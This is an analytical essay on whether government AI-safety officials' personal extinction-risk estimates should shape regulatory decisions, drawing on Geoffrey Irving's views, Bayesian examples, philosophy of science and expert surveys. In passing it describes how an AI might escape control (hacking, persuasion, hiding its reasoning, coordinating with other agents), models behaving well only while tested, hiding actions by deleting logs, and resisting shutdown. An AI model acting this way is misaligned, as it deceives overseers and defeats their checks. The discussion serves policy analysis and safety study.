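# Whether a government safety official's personal views on AI risk should affect regulatory decisions about AI companies

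## The officials, the bodies they work for and the decisions they make

Several governments employ specialists to test advanced AI models and advise ministers about them. The European Union also has officials who enforce the law against developers, the companies that train the models. Some of these specialists believe that AI may kill very large numbers of people. For example, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and called for a pause in AI development in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an essay for TIME magazine. Others in government think such fears are exaggerated. People disagree about whether either belief should affect how a government treats a company.

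### Irving's estimate

Irving wrote that he was not claiming precision for the figure and meant it to draw attention to how many of the basic arguments about AI's future remain open. He doubts anyone will settle them before it is too late to change course, and he thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. Someone else could accept all of his reasons and arrive at 20% or 70%, which is consistent with his disclaimer.

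Irving's essay briefly covers how an AI system could kill everyone. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary that the site Newsroom America ran the same day, he thinks the system would need only four kinds of skill: hacking from one computer system to another, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents. He argues that developers already deliberately train AI for very similar skills.

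Capability alone does not kill anyone, and more of Irving's case concerns whether people could keep such a system under control. He explained this at length in an interview with Tom Reed, a former colleague, for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast. Developers plan to train a good character into their models, have models help supervise other models, and watch closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work, but it bothers him that all the evidence for it comes from models that are still weaker than people in important respects. He expects an abrupt change once models become more capable than the people who grade them.

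His examples come from systems he knows. Around 2022 his team at DeepMind had a chatbot, Sparrow, that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team trained it to write poems, it still avoided them in factual answers but wrote horrible racist verse. In a related failure, a Go program that trains only against one weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong one. A model that learns to satisfy a human grader less able than itself might fail in the same way.

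Using models to supervise models also has a known weakness. When Irving was at OpenAI, his colleague Beth Barnes ran experiments in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who did not know it. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so complicated that the honest one suspected a flaw but could not find it. Irving says there is still no good solution.

Reed put two objections to Irving. The first was that more capable models should carry good behaviour over to new situations more reliably than Sparrow did. Irving half agrees, but would not rely on it. The second was that models trained on tasks lasting a week or a month may never learn to pursue a plan that takes years. Irving rejects this because a plan lasting several years can consist of week-long pieces. Reed noted in his summary of the interview that developers can try again when an attempt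 to make a model more capable fails, but may not get a second attempt after a bad enough failure of control.

Irving traced his disagreement with Dario Amodei, now head of the developer Anthropic, to blackboard arguments at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected good behaviour to generalise as models grew, and Irving did not. The disagreement predates the UK institute and nearly every model the institute has tested. It seems to depend on how far each man trusts extrapolation rather than on any particular test result.

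### What he said in office

Irving was no longer an official when he published the estimate. He had joined the institute in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI*, an undated farewell post, he gave family reasons for leaving and said he would continue to advise the institute. The exact date he left is not public, but he was still giving interviews as chief scientist in March 2026, and by 29 June, when Reed recorded their conversation, he was talking about the institute as a place he had left.

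He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to keep superintelligent AI aligned, or behaving as people intend. Resolution says its founding team draws on the institute's alignment researchers. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which Resolution describes as its only initial funder, has granted it $160 million, $52 million of which is conditional on hiring and computing needs. The 50% figure therefore comes from someone who has a professional interest in how seriously people take the alignment problem and who does not speak for the British government.

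When he spoke for the institute, he warned about the risk but seems never to have publicly put a number on it. In July 2025, when the institute launched a coalition to fund alignment research, Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) quoted him as saying, without giving a probability, that misaligned systems could act "beyond our ability to control", with global consequences.

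Nathan Labenz asked Geoffrey Irving about the chance of doom in March 2026, in Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. Irving had said that current safety methods would not deliver many "nines" of reliability (one nine is 90%, two are 99%), and Labenz asked whether that implied at least a 10% chance of doom. Irving declined to answer, saying that he did not give numbers to things "as a civil servant". He did say that the institute regarded loss of control over AI as a potential catastrophe, and that anyone 99% sure of fast progress, or of serious obstacles to it, was probably wrong. He added that what he was free to say was mostly the official view too.

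About three months later, after leaving government, he told Reed that the right time to slow AI development was "now", if not earlier, and that he thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two or three years. Outsiders can't know whether he already held the 50% estimate in March, though it would be a little surprising if he had formed it only after he left. An official who gives no number may well have one, and it could be low or high, since the same reticence would have kept a 1% estimate out of the interview.

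### What p(doom) means

Labenz was asking for Irving's p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to the Wikipedia article *P(doom)*, the term began as an inside joke among AI researchers and spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. A p(doom) is one kind of personal risk estimate, which is the probability an individual gives to serious harm from AI, as distinct from any finding by the body that employs them.

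The definition is loose, which matters when people compare officials by their numbers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2023) began *My views on "doom"* by noting that the question has many versions. Irving's version is the probability that everyone dies, with no time limit. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a mean probability of about 14% to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power by humanity within a hundred years. Because the time frames differ and people could survive a loss of power, the gap between Irving's 50% and the survey's 14% does not simply measure how much more pessimistic Irving is.

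The same person may give more than one estimate of AI risk. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes him putting the existential threat at more than 50% in a question-and-answer session in April 2024. The two statements differ in wording and time span, so they need not conflict. But Hinton presented the lower figure as the one he would give governments, and an official could likewise give a government one estimate without disclosing another.

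### Who can give orders to a company

The British government founded Irving's former employer, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on Irving's article *Why I joined AISI* on the institute's website. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, who test leading models before and after public release and brief policymakers on what they find.

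The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. It would not declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. Its early tests would cover dangerous uses such as cybercrime and weapons, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. In her foreword, the then science secretary conceded that some of these risks were contentious, and she wanted the institute to move the argument from speculation towards evidence. To do that, the institute needs staff who take a disputed risk seriously enough to build a test for it.

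The institute has gained no powers since. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces a written question from October of that year asking whether the government planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not commit to any and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute still cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, which proved insufficient for 17 days in the autumn of 2026.

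Its American counterpart also began as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department of Commerce. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its name has since changed again, and its initials are now CAISSI. It too tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot give them orders.

The EU's AI Office, by contrast, is part of a regulator, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine the companies that provide them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A mistaken official in Brussels could therefore cause a product to be taken off the market, while one in London or Washington can give bad advice or publish a misleading result.

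### Four kinds of job

These bodies differ in their legal powers and in the work their staff do. The term "safety official" covers at least four jobs: tester, adviser, decision-maker, and chair of a scientific report. An official's personal estimate of AI risk influences the work in a different way in each job.

Testers design experiments on a model and report the results. Their beliefs mostly affect what they test, how hard they try and when they stop. Irving told Labenz that two teams at the institute worked on whether models behave as intended, partly because people in government and elsewhere had pushed back against the idea of losing control to AI, and he wanted evidence to show them. Someone who thought the idea silly might never have set up those teams. Beliefs have less influence on the result once a test exists. According to Labenz, the institute's red team, whose members attack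 a model's safeguards as an adversary would, has never failed to get past them. A colleague who put the probability of human extinction at zero would get the same result from the same attacks.

An adviser tells ministers what the results mean and what they might do about them, and the adviser's personal estimate of the risk can shape all of that work. In his first days at the institute, Irving gave technical advice on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. Ministers can ignore an adviser or ask another one, but to discount advice sensibly they need to know something of what the adviser believes. The habit of not giving numbers may keep the public from knowing this, even where ministers do.

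A decision-maker, such as a Commission official with a say over a fine, is in a more delicate position because a particular company could lose from the decision. That company can reasonably ask whether the official had made up their mind before reading the file. The official's exact beliefs matter a good deal here, because a person can be sure that AI in general is very dangerous and still keep an open mind about whether this company has broken a particular rule.

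In 2023 the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent AI researchers, to chair the writing of an international report on the science of advanced AI. Bengio has spoken of a probability of around 20% that AI turns out catastrophically. The government specified that the report would summarise existing research and make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and it provided a writing group of other academics and a panel of advisers from the participating countries. The chair cannot order anyone to do anything, so the worry is that a chair with strong views could slant the report, affecting which studies get a paragraph and whether a finding is described with "suggests" or "shows".

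Some people hold more than one of these jobs. Bengio also sits on the UK institute's advisory board. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer while she was the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records her appointment that September as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. When a tester is also an adviser, a belief that could do little harm in the laboratory may also affect the advice ministers receive.

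### Two simple answers

One view is that an official who thinks AI has an even chance of killing everyone should be disqualified from decisions about AI companies, because that official has already judged the industry and will be alarmed by a bad test result but not reassured by a good one. If this argument holds, it also disqualifies an official who is certain that the danger is imaginary, since that person will dismiss the bad result.

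The other answer is that being worried about AI helps qualify an official for the job. Governments set up these bodies because of the danger, and someone who has become frightened after working on the problem for a decade has shown that they understand it. Appointing only people who aren't worried would favour those who haven't looked very hard. But an optimist with the same ten years of experience can argue that her calm also shows she understands the problem.

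## How a personal estimate of risk enters a decision

In practice, a government decision about an AI model consists mostly of smaller choices rather than one final yes or no. Suppose a developer gives a testing body access to a new model a few weeks before release. Officials have to choose what to test, find or build a test, decide what counts as failing, interpret a result that may be unclear, and tell ministers and the public something about it. An official's personal estimate of risk can affect every one of these choices, but it does more damage in some than in others.

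### From choosing a test to announcing the result

A government safety body does not have enough staff or time to test for every conceivable danger, so what it tests for depends on what its staff think is likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The five they expected to be most severe were dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. A laboratory can design experiments for some of these, but it cannot test a model for competition between developers. An official who chooses from a list like this has a lot of influence, which is hard to see afterwards because there are no results to dispute from tests that nobody ran.

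An official's beliefs about AI risk also affect which test they pick for a given danger. One widely discussed danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. According to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, most tests for it use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly on those. They doubt that such tasks resemble real research, so they had AI agents carry out open-ended projects. Expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Someone who expects an explosion in AI progress and someone who doesn't can each choose a reasonable test and feel confirmed by the result. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their "worldview and priors" inform how they frame and study such questions. They also plan to repeat the exercise with better models, and the results could contradict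 their view.

Someone then has to decide what counts as a failure. If a model breaks into a practice computer network in 3 attempts out of 100, a worried official might call that a failure because a criminal can make a hundred attempts in an afternoon, while a more relaxed one might disagree because real networks have people defending them. This is a reasonable argument, but it is much better to have it before the test than after, when everybody knows which company will suffer.

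An official's personal beliefs have the most influence when test results are unclear. Suppose a model deletes a log file halfway through a task. It might have been removing clutter or hiding what it did, and an official who already thinks that models deceive people will find the second explanation more natural. Even when everyone agrees on the facts, the public statement can be worded to reassure or to warn. "We found no evidence that the model is dangerous" and "we could not rule out that the model is dangerous" may both be true of the same results.

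### Two officials and one test

Some of this influence is legitimate. People who start from different beliefs should interpret the same evidence differently, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the difference.

Two hypothetical officials are deciding whether to delay the release of a model. The optimist thinks the model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and the pessimist thinks it has a 20% chance. These are their priors, the probabilities they hold before seeing new evidence. They agree about everything else, including that the harm would be 20 times as bad as a delay and that a delay would prevent it. If a delay counts as a loss of 1, releasing the model has an expected loss of 20 × *p*, where *p* is the probability of harm. Each official should therefore delay whenever *p* is above 1/20, or 5%. Without new evidence, the optimist would release the model and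 the pessimist would delay it.

Now they run a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the optimist expects 10 to be dangerous. The test would flag 8 of those and 99 of the 990 safe ones, so 7.5% of the flagged models (8 of 107) would be dangerous. The pessimist expects 200 to be dangerous. The test would flag 160 of those and 80 of the 800 safe ones, so 67% of the flagged models (160 of 240) would be dangerous. Both figures are above 5%, so both officials would delay if the test flagged the model.

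If the model passes the test, the optimist and the pessimist disagree about releasing it. The optimist expects only 2 dangerous models among the 893 that pass, about 0.2%. The pessimist expects 40 among 760, or 5.3%, and still wants to delay. Suppose the model then passes a second test that is as good as the first and independent of it. Of the pessimist's 40 dangerous models that passed the first test, 8 would also pass the second, as would 648 of the 720 safe ones. The pessimist now estimates the risk at 1.2% and agrees to the release.

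| Evidence | Optimist | Pessimist | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1% | 20% | They split |
| One flag | 7.5% | 67% | Both delay |
| One clean result | 0.2% | 5.3% | They split |
| Two clean results | 0.05% | 1.2% | Both release |

The same calculation is shorter in odds. Bayes' rule is then:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. It is 80/10, or 8, for a flag and 20/90, or about 0.22, for a clean result. Both officials multiply their odds that the model is dangerous by the same ratio, so the pessimist's odds remain about 25 times the optimist's whatever the test shows. They still agree about what to do once the evidence has moved both their estimates to the same side of the threshold.

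Priors therefore matter most where evidence is weak. With a much better test, one that flags 99% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones, it would hardly matter which of the two the government had hired. A single clean result would lower the pessimist's estimate from 20% to about 0.25%, and a single flag would raise the optimist's from 1% to 50%.

The example assumes that the test results are independent and that the officials agree on how good the test is. The results are not independent if a dangerous model can tell when it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over. Such a model will probably pass the second test for the same reason it passed the first, so the pessimist should stay near 5.3%. The officials may also disagree about the test. A pessimist who thinks it catches only 40% of dangerous models would be at about 14% after one clean result and would need four clean results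 in all to get below 5%. Testers can partly settle that disagreement by trying the test on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. But a very capable model might hide its behaviour better than those models do, so an official's judgment of the test still depends partly on their general views about AI.

### What a mistake costs

The officials set the threshold at 5% because they agreed that harm would be 20 times as bad as delay. They did not get that ratio from a test, and reasonable people could choose a different one.

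At a ratio of 10, the threshold rises to 10%. Both officials now release the model after one clean result, but they disagree if the test flags it, because the optimist's estimate is then 7.5% and the optimist would still release it. At a ratio of 100, the threshold falls to 1%, and the pessimist waits for a third clean result. Above a ratio of about 2,000, even the optimist wants to delay after two clean results.

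Many people would put the ratio far higher than that if the harm in question is extinction. In a blog post, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. With stakes this high, almost any prior justifies almost any delay, so an official ought to be suspicious of the method even while worrying about the model. The calculation also assumes that delay prevents the harm. If a less careful company releases a similar model a month later, the government has borne the downsides of the delay for little benefit.

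Nobody can work out an official's estimate of risk from a decision alone, either. An optimist who thinks harm is 500 times as bad as delay will hold back a model that has passed its test, while a pessimist who puts the ratio at 15 will allow its release. A company whose model is held back may complain about the official's alarming view of AI when the two actually disagree about how much its lost sales matter.

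### Can scientists leave values out?

Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1950s under the name of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Richard Rudner started the modern debate in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a machine is stamping belt buckles correctly. On this view, a tester who writes "this model is safe" has made a moral judgment, even if unknowingly.

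Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He pointed out that the same hypothesis may bear on several actions, and that being wrong may do more harm in some cases than in others. Wrongly believing that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus is worse if doctors will give it to children than if vets will give it to animals, so no single level of evidence settles when a scientist should "accept" that it is clean.

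Jeffrey's arrangement suits the two officials fairly well. A tester could tell ministers that the likelihood ratio is 0.22, and they could each do their own multiplication, using their own priors and their own views of how bad each outcome would be. But officials would have to be more candid than they often are. When Irving declined to give numbers in office, he declined to do what Jeffrey thought was the scientist's whole job. An adviser who calls a risk "serious" but won't give a probability has combined a probability and a value judgment in one word, and the minister can't separate them.

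Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can simply report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who announces a probability of 5% accepts the hypothesis that it is 5%, and must again decide that the evidence for this is good enough. A follower of Jeffrey can say that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. That seems right philosophically, but it doesn't much help a tester who has to write down a figure and defend it.

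Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) applies the argument to laboratory work, using studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and reached different tumour counts. A pathologist will tend to overstate the danger by calling all the borderline slides malignant, or understate it by calling them all benign. These judgments go into the data before anyone calculates a probability, so the probability the minister receives already reflects them. The deleted log file is ambiguous in the same way. If testers see forty such incidents, counting them all as deception or all as accidents changes the likelihood ratio, even though the formula stays the same.

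Douglas did not conclude that anything goes. In her book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) she distinguished two roles for values. They may help a scientist decide how much evidence is enough, which she called an indirect role. They may not serve as evidence themselves, which would be a direct role. An official may record a doubtful incident as possible deception because missing a real case would be worse than raising a false alarm. An official who records it that way because AI development ought to stop has cheated. The same goes for a colleague who calls it an accident because the country needs a successful AI industry. (Douglas does allow values a direct role in choosing what to study, which is some comfort to the official who picks the tests.)

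Outsiders will find it hard to tell these two apart, because both produce the same entry in the record. The permissible kind also raises a democratic concern, since nobody elected the testers to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger. Gregor Betz argued in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can avoid much of the problem by hedging their claims until what remains is beyond reasonable doubt. For a testing body, this would mean reporting 12 clear cases of deception, 20 clear accidents and 8 cases that the staff could not classify. Douglas is surely right that somebody still has to decide what "clear" means, but reporting the 8 separately gives an official's beliefs less influence over the results and adds only a line to a table.

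### Why p(doom) is not the prior

The pessimist's 20% was the chance that one particular model causes serious harm. A p(doom) such as Irving's is usually about future systems more capable than today's and an outcome far worse than the harms considered in most release decisions.

Suppose an official gives a 50% chance that AI eventually kills everyone, and expects developers to release 200 more major models before the matter is settled. If every release carried the same risk, the risk from each would be about 0.35%. An official with this view presumably thinks later models are much more dangerous, so their estimate for the next release should be lower still. Either figure is below the 1% estimate given by the other official, the optimist.

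For example, in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He did so after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Anthropic regularly releases models, and Hubinger almost certainly doesn't think each release has a one-in-ten chance of ending the world. He and his colleague also reached opposite conclusions about whether to stay at the company, despite having similar fears.

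A low estimate of extinction risk can also accompany a high estimate of the risk the regulator is assessing. An official who finds extinction absurd might still think it quite likely that a new model will help criminals shut down a hospital.

Another difficulty is that many estimates depend on what governments do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) mentions a reported estimate of 70% within three years by Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A regulator can't simply use that figure, because whether there will be regulation is what the regulator is deciding. An unconditional p(doom) is also hard to use, because it already includes the person's guess about how well regulators will do their jobs.

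The economist and columnist Tim Harford doubts that p(doom) estimates are much use for decisions. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he writes that people make predictions for many reasons, including to get attention and to build a reputation. He also retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even if the forecast was perfectly accurate, it would have missed the important fact that the demand would come from laptops and game consoles. An official could likewise have exactly the right p(doom) and still not know which test to run.

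A p(doom) can still be relevant. An official whose estimate is high because they think current training methods produce models that only appear well behaved has reason to start with a higher probability that the model under review is dangerous, and to trust a clean test less. Another official's estimate may be high because they fear a race between companies. They may think this model is harmless in itself but worry that releasing it will speed up development of the next one. They should state that worry as a possible harm of release, and not let it raise their estimate of the probability that this model is dangerous. It is therefore more important for officials to disclose the reasoning behind the number than the number itself.

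### How far experts disagree

Experts disagree widely about AI risk, which makes it harder for a government to treat an official with an unusual estimate as an outlier and ask for an explanation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates ranging from effectively zero, by the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

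Surveys show roughly where most opinion lies. The 2023 survey of AI researchers also asked 1,321 of them about the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%, so a minority with high estimates pulled the mean well above the typical answer. Before the event, which took place at Harvard, the organisers put nearly the same question to the audience, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend an event about AI risk are not a random sample, and neither are people who apply for jobs at a safety institute. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported the results of putting the same question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Because these models learn from what people have written,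 it is doubtful that their answers count as independent evidence.

Forecasting panels try to get better estimates by asking about events that someone could later check. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly polls a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It defines an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Four leading AI models, asked a similar question that September, gave median forecasts of 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%.

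Those figures look much less alarming than the ones from Saeri and colleagues, whose experts gave each of 18 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5%. These estimates assume that governments and companies take no extra precautions, but five risks stayed above 10% even with practical precautions. Much of the gap comes from how Saeri and colleagues defined "catastrophe". They counted anything above a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, so an AI failure that killed nobody could qualify.

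The forecasting panel's answers depend so much on the definition of disaster that a newspaper could truthfully report that the same forecasters think it more likely than not or give it a one-in-fifty chance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70%, and the public only 35%. If such an event happens, the experts gave it a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, or very roughly a 15% chance overall within five years. For losses of $100 billion, then, the two panels are not so far apart, although the panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted is still more pessimistic, because its figures are for single risks.

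The forecasts also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert in the institute's panel put the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow up to 2030 and at 5% if it is rapid. Two officials with different estimates might therefore disagree mainly about the speed of AI progress, which they can observe.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher doesn't need a high p(doom) to hold this policy view. The arithmetic above suggests that someone with an estimate of 5% would reach the same conclusion if they expected the harm from a catastrophe to be severe enough.

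### Why they disagree, and whether talking helps

Field's survey is one of the few attempts to find the reasons behind people's estimates of AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, and 111 responded. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and can be switched off, and thinks talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group sees future AI as an agent that will tend to develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on a five-point scale of agreement with the statement "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

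The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. About 63% of all respondents either had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Studying the arguments may lead people to accept them, but people who are already worried are also more likely to study them, and a survey can't separate the two effects. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or some ten people, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Field also found that the most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a government that wants knowledge of both machine learning and safety research may have to hire both more and less worried people.

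Kapoor and colleagues instead classify people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. Many heads of AI companies fall into the same group as some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both expect superintelligence to overcome those obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and would put more effort into making society resilient. An official with that outlook could be quite worried about AI and still prefer strengthening the defences of banks and hospitals to delaying a model, a preference no one could infer from the official's p(doom).

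In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether well-informed people would converge on an estimate of AI risk if they argued it out. It ran an "adversarial collaboration" with 22 people, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned participants were AI experts who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and should change somebody's mind.

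*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, in *Risk Analysis*) reports that AI-risk sceptics and people more concerned about the risk hardly changed their views after weeks of discussion. One of the questions most likely to narrow their disagreement was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about one of the twenty percentage points between the two sides' risk estimates. Misunderstanding did not explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments. Their expectations for the next few years were also broadly similar. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they differed about the longer run and in their general outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and wanted strong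 evidence before believing otherwise.

This is one small study from 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since, so the same 22 people might converge more today. The institute's larger panel provides weak evidence against this. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the panel's eighth round of questions, 74% of participants were still within one point of their first forecast of how important a technology AI would be. Among experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be the technology of the century rose from 38% to 53%, but people seem to revise their views only a little at a time. If a government waits for its officials to agree about the long-run danger before it decides about a particular model, it will wait a long time, whereas the two officials in the example needed only one more clean test.

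When the study's question widened to severe harm of several kinds over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or in human well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, so much of the disagreement was about when things might go wrong and how badly.

Most people in government have never gone through anything like this exercise, and their estimates may rest on very little. Gowers, a Fields medalist, describes how he came to examine his own. For years climate change worried him more than AI. Part of him resisted looking into AI risk because he feared what he would have to do if he came to believe, say, that there was a 30% chance of everyone dying within five years. He had once avoided reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for much the same reason, having heard that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

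In January 2025 he recorded a long conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone. His own main argument was that an AI would need wants to want to kill us. He now regards the arguments he had then as "layer-1", meaning the ones that people think of first and that others worked out replies to long ago. In the autumn of 2026 he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be, and he read Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the subject within a day. He still says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

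On a form, Gowers's old opinion would have looked like the considered view of a distinguished mathematician. Asking an official for a number would not have revealed this kind of problem, but asking which objections to the estimate the official had heard, and what the replies were, probably would have.

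## Whether a belief can be a conflict of interest: ethics rules and legal tests

Ethics officers and judges ask whether an official stands to gain from a decision and whether the official had already made it before hearing the other side. They seldom examine how well the official has reasoned about AI. A belief about AI risk is neither a personal interest in the outcome nor a prejudgment, but the same official may have all three, and a company that wants the official removed from its case has an incentive to present them as the same thing.

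### Five things that people run together

An official has a financial stake in a decision if it could make them richer or poorer. The clearest example is owning shares in the developer being regulated. Owning shares in a competitor is nearly as bad, because the competitor gains when the government delays the developer's model.

A tie to an employer or funder influences an official less directly than owning shares does. An official who recently left a developer, or hopes to join a safety nonprofit soon, may own no shares but still want to stay on good terms with people who care about the decision.

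Public advocacy means trying to change what other people do, for example by signing an open letter calling for an AI pause or campaigning against AI regulation. Because their position is on the record, advocates have something to lose by changing their minds. An official can hold a general belief, such as that there is a 50% chance AI kills everyone, without advocating anything or even telling anyone.

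Finally, an official may prejudge a particular case, for example by deciding, before reading a company's response, that the company lied to its testers. Prejudgment does not require an opinion about AI risk, since the official might simply dislike the chief executive.

Several of these often occur together. Irving, for example, now holds a belief, has publicly called for a pause and has a tie to a nonprofit. The belief probably came first, since he disagreed with Amodei years before he took the job. Many optimists who work for developers presumably also went there because they were optimistic. A tie is therefore weak evidence that money produced the belief, although it does make the belief harder to give up.

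Stakes and ties are also easier to avoid than beliefs. A government can find an AI expert who owns no shares in developers, but it will struggle to find one with no opinion about how dangerous AI is, because even the view that the risk is zero is an opinion.

### How scientific bodies draw the line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, has faced the same problem, because many climate scientists are worried about the climate. In its conflict-of-interest policy, the IPCC (2024) uses "bias" for a strongly held point of view and says that a conflict of interest exists where someone could secure "a direct and material gain" through a report's conclusions. Under this policy, an author who believes a view is correct but does not stand to gain from it personally has no conflict. The IPCC deals with bias by choosing authors with different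 perspectives.

The IPCC took this approach partly on outside advice. According to one of its background papers, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies that had reviewed the panel's work, suggested looking at how an American body distinguished strong points of view from conflicts of interest. IPBES, the panel's counterpart for biodiversity, drafted its own policy in almost the same words.

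The IPCC policy covers only current interests, so a pending job application counts but the possibility of applying one day does not. Authors may have to disclose a seat on the board of an advocacy group, although the seat is not necessarily a conflict. The disclosure form has questions about investments, research funding, speaking fees and expert testimony for outside organisations, but not about what the author thinks will happen to the climate.

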